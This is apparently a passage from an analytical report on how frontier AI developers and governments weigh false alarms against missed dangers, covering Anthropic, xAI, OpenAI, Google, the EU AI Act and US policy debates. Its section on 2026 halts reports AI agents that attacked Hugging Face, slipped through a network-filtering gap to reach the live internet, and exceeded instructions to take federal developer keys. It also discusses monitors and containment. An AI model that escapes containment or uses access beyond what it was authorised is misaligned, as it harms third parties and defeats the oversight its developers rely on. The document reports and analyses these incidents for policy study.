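Capability thresholds can also cause false alarms. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, would have required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability did not justify the stricter safeguards at the level it had specified. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing.

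### Safeguards for a danger that Anthropic could not rule out

In October 2024, Anthropic also changed its policy so that a model was in effect presumed dangerous until testers showed otherwise. The new version required an affirmative case that the model was far enough from each threshold. The earlier version had relied on tests specified in advance, which Anthropic thought could miss new risks or be too conservative.

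This presumption decided the outcome in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. These misuse filters and security controls are meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could help them do so, but it could no longer rule this out. The rule guards against missed dangers but leads to some unnecessary safeguards.

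The safeguards were a fairly small burden. The early classifiers increased computation by about a quarter and refused a few extra requests per thousand. Looking back in February, Anthropic (2026) describes the overall cost to the company as reasonable. Anthropic did not publish a probability that the model was dangerous. If it had thought the chance was 10%, adding the safeguards was right as long as missing the danger would have been at least nine times as bad as adding them needlessly. At 1%, missing the danger would have had to be at least 99 times as bad. Either ratio is easy to defend for a weapon that could kill thousands, because a false alarm here meant adding an unnecessary filter rather than cancelling a release.

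The same review introduces the phrase "zone of ambiguity" to describe Anthropic's position. The company's models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Suppose 99% of dangerous models pass these tests, and so do 90% of models that know a lot of biology but would be little help to an attacker. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which raises a 10% chance of danger to only about 11%. Failing would be much stronger evidence against danger, but the models no longer fail. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

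With evidence this weak, whether to act depends almost entirely on the consequences of acting or not acting. Anthropic judged the evidence sufficient for its own safeguards, but found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. These judgments are consistent, because a cheap filter might be worthwhile at a 1% chance of danger, while restrictions on every developer might be justified only at a far higher chance, and 11% could easily lie between the two. But the weak external case means that capability thresholds failed to serve one of Anthropic's purposes for them, which was to produce a moment when everyone would agree that the danger had arrived.

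Anthropic has also revised its own standards. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those safeguards had to stop. It did so because it expected, plausibly, that misuse would come from many users getting around the filters rather than from a few employees stealing the model. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

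The July change narrows what counts as danger. A model can now cross the automated-research threshold by speeding up AI development only if progress is twice as fast as before and the model is a plausible cause. If AI tools greatly accelerate research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall rate constant, the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The new rule avoids some false alarms, but it will miss the danger if the slowing factors later disappear. Each revision may be an improvement, and Anthropic publishes its reasons. But a company that can change a threshold as its models approach it has not limited its miss rate in Neyman and Pearson's sense, because their limit holds only for a rule fixed before the result is known.

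### Benefits and rivals in the 2026 policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other companies did. It now argues that if it paused while less careful developers went ahead, the world could become less safe. Its current policy, in force since July, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

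Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing its rivals, it must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe the benefits of continuing. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the decision, but when the argument about rivals plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report.

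This is closer to a comparison of expected losses than anything in the earlier versions, because weighing benefits takes into account what would be lost in a false alarm, which a pure capability threshold leaves out. But the policy gives no figure for either side of the comparison. The standard of proof for the industry is a "strong argument" that, for example, attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Two honest reviewers could differ by a factor of a hundred on how much added risk those words allow.

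Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction in risk.

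In both cases, Anthropic needs good evidence about its rivals before the promise binds it. In 2024, doubt about a model's abilities led to more safeguards, whereas doubt about other companies now removes an obligation to wait. Adjusting for rivals doesn't justify such a sharp change. Suppose a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and there is a 20% chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway. The cost ratio falls from 100 to no lower than 80, and the action threshold rises from about 1% to at most about 1.2%. Yet with a 20% chance of such a rival, Anthropic would lack clear evidence that it is alone.

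Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it may well do so. But a company that has promised only to consider pausing can weigh false alarms against missed dangers however it likes.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is unusual in setting numbers. Under the risk management framework it adopted in 2025, a model may be deployed if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and lies in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict their own beliefs. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes safety training to refuse requests that would make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, among other harms. The company ran its evaluations on a version close to the final one.

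The first limit is a cap on the miss rate for individual requests. To work out from such a cap how heavily a miss is weighted against a false alarm, we also need to know the base rate and the quality of the test. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, and that the system's miss rate is exactly at the limit.

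| Discriminability (d′) | Harmless requests refused | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | about 15,000 |
| 4 | 0.9% | about 2,400 |
| 4.65 | 0.13% | about 420 |

The ratio falls as the filter improves, because a developer with a better filter could catch more harmful requests with little effect on other users but chooses not to. A fixed limit of 1 in 20 therefore becomes laxer over time unless somebody tightens it.

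One limit for all restricted queries can't suit both shoplifting and weapons. If a wrong refusal wastes one minute of a user's time, a ratio of 420 means a harmful answer is as bad as seven lost hours. That might be reasonable for advice on shoplifting. For weapons, suppose one answer in a million leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Each answer then causes a thousandth of a death on average, a harm of $10,000 at the value American agencies place on a life. If a wrong refusal costs 50 cents, the ratio is 20,000, and the best miss rate for the strongest filter in the table is about 0.7%.

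The limit protects even less against an attacker who keeps trying. If every rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting one within 14 attempts. In practice, the model may readily answer requests on a few topics and always refuse the rest, in which case an attacker would need fewer attempts on those few topics and would get nothing on the others.

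The second limit is much harder to interpret. If half of the answers a model gives under pressure are lies, and an operator must use all of them or none, using them makes sense only if a lie does no more harm than losing an honest answer. Few people would accept that for medical advice. But the test deliberately provokes lying. If such pressure arises in one conversation in a thousand, and the model is otherwise honest, only about one answer in 2,000 is a lie. Using the model would then make sense even if a lie did up to about 2,000 times as much harm as losing an honest answer.

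The limit might also be meant as a warning sign that a model could deceive its overseers. In that case, we can't infer a ratio from it without estimating how often trustworthy and untrustworthy models exceed it. I doubt the number came from such a calculation.

### The halts of 2026

Developers stopped or restricted several systems in 2026, and incidents prompted the longest training pauses more than test scores did.

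In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. On 7 August, it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published this on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported the hold.

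OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" to its research without giving a total. Its only figure is for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computation as the model use being monitored. The alarm about Astra was correct about capability, since OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that OpenAI was already planning in December 2025 on the assumption that new models could pose a high risk.

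The most precise halting rule in these documents covers individual alerts. When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If one in 100 unresolved alerts is genuine, pausing is right when a missed breach is more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. This seems a safe assumption, because staff can restart a paused job within hours, while an agent that has broken out may do lasting damage.

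OpenAI's second pause followed a containment failure on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

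OpenAI's argument for safety had failed. The company had assumed that the model could not reach the internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. If each protection fails 1% of the time and they are independent, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If the first can no longer be relied on, the figure is one in 100. OpenAI's risk estimate could therefore have risen a hundredfold even though the agent had done nothing worse than contact a chatbot. OpenAI would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had made further attempts to break the system.

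*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connects the pause with a different disclosure made a few hours earlier. Over the summer, OpenAI agents searching federal websites had exceeded their instructions. Some found developer keys for Education Department data, and others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. No nonpublic information appears to have leaked. OpenAI later dated the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October, although the wider halt was announced only around 25 September.

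On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would extend the burden of proof from release to training, where OpenAI's worst incidents had occurred. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

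Other developers drew different conclusions from the summer's events. Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

Google restricted a release instead of stopping training. At the end of September, it released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts because it feared that hackers would misuse the model, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. It also gave the US government early access. Google planned to collect testers' feedback before making the model widely available, but did not say when the restriction would end.

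Releasing a model only to vetted defenders sacrifices fewer benefits than withholding it from everyone. Suppose a missed danger would be 100 times as bad as withholding an acceptable model. If defenders would provide 30% of the benefits and cause only 1% of the harm, a restricted release prevents 99% of the harm and loses 70% of the benefits. The harm prevented if the model is dangerous is then about 141 times the benefits lost if it is acceptable, so restricting release is justified at a 0.7% chance of danger, slightly lower than the 1% needed to justify withholding the model. The advantage grows if defenders use the time to repair the flaws that attackers would have exploited.

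| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face; signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Agent reached the live internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Google, September | Fear of misuse by hackers | General release of Gemini 4 Argon | No end date announced |

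All three guard against missed dangers and can be reversed. None shows what a developer would do if the evidence warranted permanently giving up a finished model, the case in which a false alarm would do the most harm.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but sets no acceptable level of either. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

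A computing threshold is a very crude test of danger. It will flag some harmless models and miss small, dangerous ones, but after a false alarm at this stage, the developer only has to do paperwork and testing and does not lose its product.

The developer has to show that a very large model is exceptional, but the burden of proof moves to the Commission when it wants to intervene. It can order a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Where necessary, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it for refusing. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. Dividing the burden this way makes sense if halts are much more expensive than tests, but the law leaves the Commission to decide how much evidence is enough.

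Between those two steps, developers largely judge themselves. The code of practice that accompanies the Act asks them to define levels of risk mainly in terms of capabilities, leave a safety margin, and proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and some models used only internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight.

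That framework also covers OpenAI's duties under California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A risk threshold needs both a size of harm and a tolerable probability, and the law gives only the first. It also doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

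The US federal government has relied on executive pressure and voluntary promises. Hürriyet Daily News reports that in June 2026 the government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models it had already released, and later set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release. At the time of the suspension, Congress had passed no law specifying how dangerous a model must be before the government could restrict it, or who had to prove the danger.

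In September, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House pledging to police the risks of their own systems. The companies still decide whether to release a model. Outside auditors could make it harder for them to misreport their evidence, but auditors cannot tell whether a company struck the right balance between false alarms and missed dangers unless someone has defined that balance. President Trump has indicated that false alarms worry him. He told reporters in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

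Three major proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would go further, according to Transformer. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

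Prior approval and a power to block differ most when tests are too weak to show whether a model is dangerous, as in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity. Prior approval then keeps the model unreleased, while a power to block leaves it on sale. A legislator who chooses between them is therefore judging how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. If the chance of danger is 10%, prior approval is the better rule when the answer is more than nine, and a power to block is better when it is less.

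### Which rules settle the cost ratio

None of these developers or governments states how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, but we can infer a figure from some of their rules if we make an assumption about how common danger is.

| Rule | If the evidence is unclear | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 | Add the safeguards | Implied: at least 9, if the chance of danger was 10% |
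| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Pause | Implied: at least 99, if one alert in 100 is genuine |
| xAI's limit on restricted queries | Release if the measured rate is low enough | Implied: about 420 to 15,000, depending on the filter |
| xAI's limit on dishonesty | Release if the measured rate is low enough | Implied: anything from 1 to about 2,000 |
| Anthropic's policy of July 2026 | The company weighs risks and benefits | Open |
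| Google's critical capability levels | Don't launch without "appropriate" mitigations | Open |
| EU AI Act | Test and report; the Commission must justify a restriction | Open |
| White House accord | The company decides | Open |
| Prior approval under the MONITOR Act | Wait for approval | Implied: at least 9, if the chance of danger is 10% |

The figures aren't comparable, because a false alarm results in a filter in the first row, a short pause in the second, a refused request in the third and a delayed product in the last. The implied ratios also come mostly from decisions that are easy to reverse. For more expensive decisions, such as withholding a finished model, the documents use words like "acceptable", "appropriate" and "justified". A developer could use any of these words whether its cost ratio was 20 or 6,000, and outsiders could not tell which.

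## Who may decide how the two errors are weighed

If a policy does not specify how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, whoever applies it must choose a figure, knowingly or not. That person is often an evaluator, who knows how to test models but has no special authority to judge how much harm is worth risking. Many evaluators would rather report their findings and let somebody else weigh the errors. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether that is possible.

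### Whether evaluators can leave the weighing to others

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

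Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. If tests on a batch of polio vaccine find no live virus, the batch may be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe will mislead either the doctor or the vet. Applying the strictest standard anyone needs doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone else. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let each user combine it with their own judgment of how bad each error would be.

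The same applies to a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous. A company that wants to use it internally, under close supervision, might judge a missed danger 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That puts the action threshold at 4.8%, so the company should go ahead. For publishing the weights, the ratio might be 1,000 and the threshold 0.1%, so the company should not publish. The same probability can inform both decisions as long as "dangerous" means the same thing in each, but no single verdict suits both.

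Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which also requires a judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account does not resemble ordinary science. Physics books, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

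Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, pointed out that scientists choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret unclear cases before they have any result to report. Each choice may be wrong, and each can make one kind of error more likely than the other. One example is the choice of significance level in animal studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Officials who receive only the conclusion can't reweigh those risks.

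In the 20-task hacking test, the choice of how to grade partial solutions can reverse the verdict. Suppose a model fully solves three tasks and partly solves two more. If the evaluator counts the partial solutions as failures, the likelihood ratio is 0.065, and the probability of danger falls from a base rate of 10% to 0.7%. If the evaluator counts them as solved, the ratio is 2.3 and the probability rises to 21%. A regulator with an action threshold of 1% would release the model after the first report and halt it after the second, without knowing that the grading rule had made the difference. Ideally, the evaluator should measure how often dangerous and acceptable models solve the tasks under each grading rule, but there are rarely enough known dangerous models to do this.

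Benchmarks in general involve such choices. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that benchmarks both describe what a system does and rate it as better or worse. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's and Douglas's argument to a contest in which researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes, with poor results. Governments may pass up effective policies if people wrongly conclude from this that such outcomes are hard to predict, or spend money on predictions that fail if people wrongly conclude the opposite.

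Not all philosophers accept the argument. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, think that bringing social values into scientific inference invites wishful thinking and makes agreement harder, because scientists can eventually settle disputes about evidence but not about values. They also note that an investigator can avoid one kind of arbitrariness by fixing the standard in advance. They write mainly about science in general, and they distinguish accepting a scientific claim from making a practical decision. Releasing a model is a practical decision, so their argument is a reason to keep the evaluator's report separate from the verdict, as Jeffrey wanted.

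Evaluators can therefore leave most of the weighing to others by fixing their definitions and grading rules before the test and reporting the result under each reasonable alternative. In the example, anyone who considers a missed danger less than about 4 times as bad as a false alarm would release the model under either grading rule, and anyone who considers it more than about 140 times as bad would halt it. Only people whose ratios fall in between need to argue about how to grade partial solutions.

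### Developers and experts

Somebody still has to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers, and developers have the best claim if the choice should go to whoever knows the system best. They can run any test, inspect the model's internal activity and watch their own staff use it, while outsiders depend on what the company shows them. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster.

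The trouble is that a developer receives much of the benefit from a release and bears little of the harm. If R is the cost ratio when everyone's gains and losses count, a decision-maker who considers only one group's has

cost ratio for the group = R × (share of the harm it bears) / (share of the benefits it receives).

In this table, R is 100. The shares are invented, except that about 4% of the world's people are American.

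| Whose gains and losses count | Share of the harm | Share of the benefits | Cost ratio | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 1% | 20% | 5 | 17% |
| Americans | 4% | 40% | 10 | 9% |
| Everyone outside the United States | 96% | 60% | 160 | 0.6% |
| Everyone alive | 100% | 100% | 100 | 1% |
| Everyone alive and one future generation | 200% | 100% | 200 | 0.5% |

With these shares, a purely selfish developer would release a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is ten times the threshold for everyone together.

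Real developers are not purely selfish, but outsiders have trouble telling how selfish they are. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic has recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. They add that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can't be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company's judgment of whether a system is too dangerous may therefore depend on who within the company makes it.

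Independent scientists can judge the evidence and usually have less to gain. But knowing how likely a harm is doesn't give them a mandate to decide how much of it other people should risk. They also disagree about the likelihood. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. In its survey, the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or worried people may be more likely to study them. Either way, a panel of safety researchers will probably give a higher estimate than a panel of general machine-learning experts, so whoever appoints the panel partly determines the decision.

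### Governments and people without a vote

Voters can remove a government that weighs the errors badly, but they can't remove a company or a panel. Even OpenAI makes this argument. Its head of global affairs writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and calls for democratically accountable standards instead.

However, elected officials answer to the voters of one country, and only until the next election. In the table, a US government that faithfully served its own citizens would allow a model with a 5% chance of danger, although the rest of the world would want it halted at anything above 0.6%. Elections can lower the cost ratio further. If half of Americans' benefits but only a tenth of their expected harm came before the next election, a government that cared only about winning it would have a cost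 ratio of 2 instead of 10. Officials can also be biased toward caution because, like drug regulators, they get blamed for visible victims.

A government may also decline to choose how the two errors are weighed, in which case the developer's ratio between them applies. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's increasingly urgent warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington.

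Foreigners can ask their own governments to ban a model, but a ban offers little protection against a pandemic or cyberattack that starts abroad, and people not yet born can't ask anyone. A legislature could tell its regulator to count foreign deaths the same as domestic ones, or to include one future generation. The last row of the table assumes that this generation would lose as much from a catastrophe as people alive today, and nothing from a wrongful halt. The second assumption is reasonable for a halt of a few months but not for a permanent one, which would also deprive later generations of the model's benefits.

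Counting people's interests is different from letting them decide. An official who speaks for foreigners or future people has to guess what they would accept, and they cannot dismiss an official who guesses wrongly.

### Consent, and what surveys measure

People have a strong claim to decide whether they will bear a risk. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even for an operation that is clearly worth the risk. But the risk of surgery falls on the patient who consents, while a pandemic caused by releasing a model could also reach people who never agreed to the release. Getting everyone's consent is not a realistic requirement at this scale. If each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000. A halt wouldn't get everyone's consent either, because some people who hoped the model would lead to a cure would object.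 A rule of unanimous consent would therefore keep whichever option counts as the default.

A random sample of the public could give these ratios instead, by judging how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger. With 200 people, there is a 95% chance that the sample's median answer lies between the 43rd and 57th percentiles of the whole public's answers. That is probably accurate enough, given how widely the ratios differ, provided respondents understand the question.

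Surveys about AI catastrophe usually measure how likely people think it is, not how much risk they would accept. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the 1,321 who estimated the probability of extinction or lasting disempowerment gave a median of 5%. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted this question, but added "unimpeded" in parentheses and offered bands of probability instead of a free answer. The median answer from its self-selected audience was in the 40% to 60% band.

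A person's estimate of a risk does not show how much risk they would accept. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and would accept up to 10% would go ahead, while a less pessimistic person who puts it at 1% but would accept no more than 0.1% would halt.

A survey of tolerated risk would also have to name the alternative to taking the risk. With Jones's formulas, the highest acceptable risk of extinction was 4.9% when the alternative was never using AI, but 0.19% when it was a one-year halt, so an answer of "2%" could support either verdict. The survey would also need answer options much narrower than 20 percentage points, because the action thresholds for cost ratios of 100 or more are below 1%. People find such small probabilities hard to tell apart, so it might be easier to ask how many wrongly halted models they would accept to stop one dangerous one. The number at which they are indifferent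 is their cost ratio.

### Combining different cost ratios

Even after a perfect survey, someone would still have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose three people consider a missed danger 5, 20 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous.

| Method | Combined cost ratio | Action threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 4.8% | Release |
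| Mean | 342 | 0.3% | Halt |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 46 | 2.1% | Release, narrowly |
| Mean of the inverted ratios | 12 | 7.7% | Release |

The second and fourth rows both use the mean of the same opinions, expressed in different units. In the second, each person says how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. In the fourth, they say how bad a false alarm is as a fraction of a missed danger. Those fractions are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.001, and their mean is about 0.084, which is a ratio of about 12. So the mean can change the verdict just because somebody chose a different error as the unit.

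The median avoids this problem. It also agrees with a majority vote, since two of the three people would release the model. Nobody can move the median by exaggerating, but the third person could raise the mean above 3,000 by claiming a ratio of 10,000. Someone who regards a missed danger as infinitely bad would make the mean infinite and so decide the matter for everyone.

But the median does not reflect how much each person stands to lose. The verdict would stay the same if the third person's ratio were a million. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the three disagree. If their ratios differ because they would suffer different losses, a government can add up the losses. Suppose a false alarm would cost them $1,000, $100 and $10, and a missed danger would cost them $5,000, $2,000 and $10,000. The totals are $1,110 and $17,000, so the combined ratio is about 15 and the verdict is to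 release. If a false alarm would instead cost each of them $100, the same three ratios would give totals of $300 and $102,500. The combined ratio would then be 342, the same as the mean, and the verdict would be to halt.

If the three would suffer the same losses but disagree about values, such as how much a life is worth compared with economic growth, there is no neutral total to calculate. A vote, and therefore the median, is then easier to defend. In reality people disagree both because their losses differ and because their values do, so a legislature could add up the losses it can measure and vote on the values still in dispute.

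### Courts and insurers

Courts offer a way to weigh the errors without a vote or a survey, by making whoever causes a harm pay for it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand said that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The weather forecasters' cost-loss rule uses the same calculation. If halting a model costs $100 million and the disaster it might cause would do $10 billion of damage, a developer that releases the model is careless whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%.

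Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. The developer still chooses the cost ratio between false alarms and missed dangers, but it has a reason to choose the one its victims would want, because its share of the harm rises from 1% towards 100%. An insurer covering a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage has to charge at least $100 million, so the developer will release the model only if the release is worth more than that.

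Legal liability works best for moderate and fairly frequent harms. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the company's ratio of the cost of a missed danger to the cost of a false alarm is at least ten times too low. In a global disaster, insurers would face claims from everywhere at once, and after human extinction no one would be alive to sue.

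### The dispute over who should pace AI

In 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories began asking for limits on their own work. In September, Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also proposed that companies and governments in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology and that slower progress would allow more time for public debate.

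Karpf answered that this plan leaves too much power with the industry. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose large fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf expected that an evaluator earning a fifth as much as the staff would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the pay were equal, he said, it would come from investors in the company.

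METR's redacted report gives Karpf's worry some support, since Anthropic, the company METR was assessing, controlled what the public could read. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. Readers could at least see that something was missing, which they can't with an ordinary company report.

David Sacks, who helps lead President Trump's science and technology council, attacked the proposals from the other side. According to Constantin, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down if they wanted but should stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to any approval process that would replace product liability. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him saying of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

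Sacks is right that a company can slow down without anyone's permission. But if each developer expects its rivals to cause the harm anyway, they may all release models they would prefer to see halted everywhere. An agreement would solve this, but Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A narrow antitrust exemption that covered safety limits but not prices would partly answer the charge that such an agreement is a cartel, although delaying new models may also reduce competition.

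By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more government power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable. VandeHei and Allen report that he would let the government block training runs or releases, and quote him as saying "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

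Compulsory rules would address Karpf's point about enforcement, but not his objection to letting the industry shape the rules. Karpf thinks Amodei consistently asks for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as tests and audits it already carries out. Sacks similarly calls the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that the requirements impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but companies with many small custom models can't. A $20 million assessment would cost 1% of the revenue from a model that earns $2 billion, but four times the revenue from one that earns $5 million.

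That charge is much weaker if the law covers only the largest developers. Lehane wants frontier requirements to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not to startups. But exempting small models has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. A rule could require testing in proportion to the possible harm rather than the size of the company.

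The two sides disagree less about liability than it may seem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting to keep existing liability and add regulation to it, so that a company couldn't escape a lawsuit just by complying with the new law. Amodei also wants American states to be free, in most areas, to go further than the federal law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own. The real disagreement is over harms too large for any company to pay for. Sacks's approach lets developers decide how to weigh the two errors in those cases, while Amodei would give the government a veto.

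OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, relies more on the laboratories. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As VandeHei and Allen describe the plan, laboratories would share these limits and would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training.

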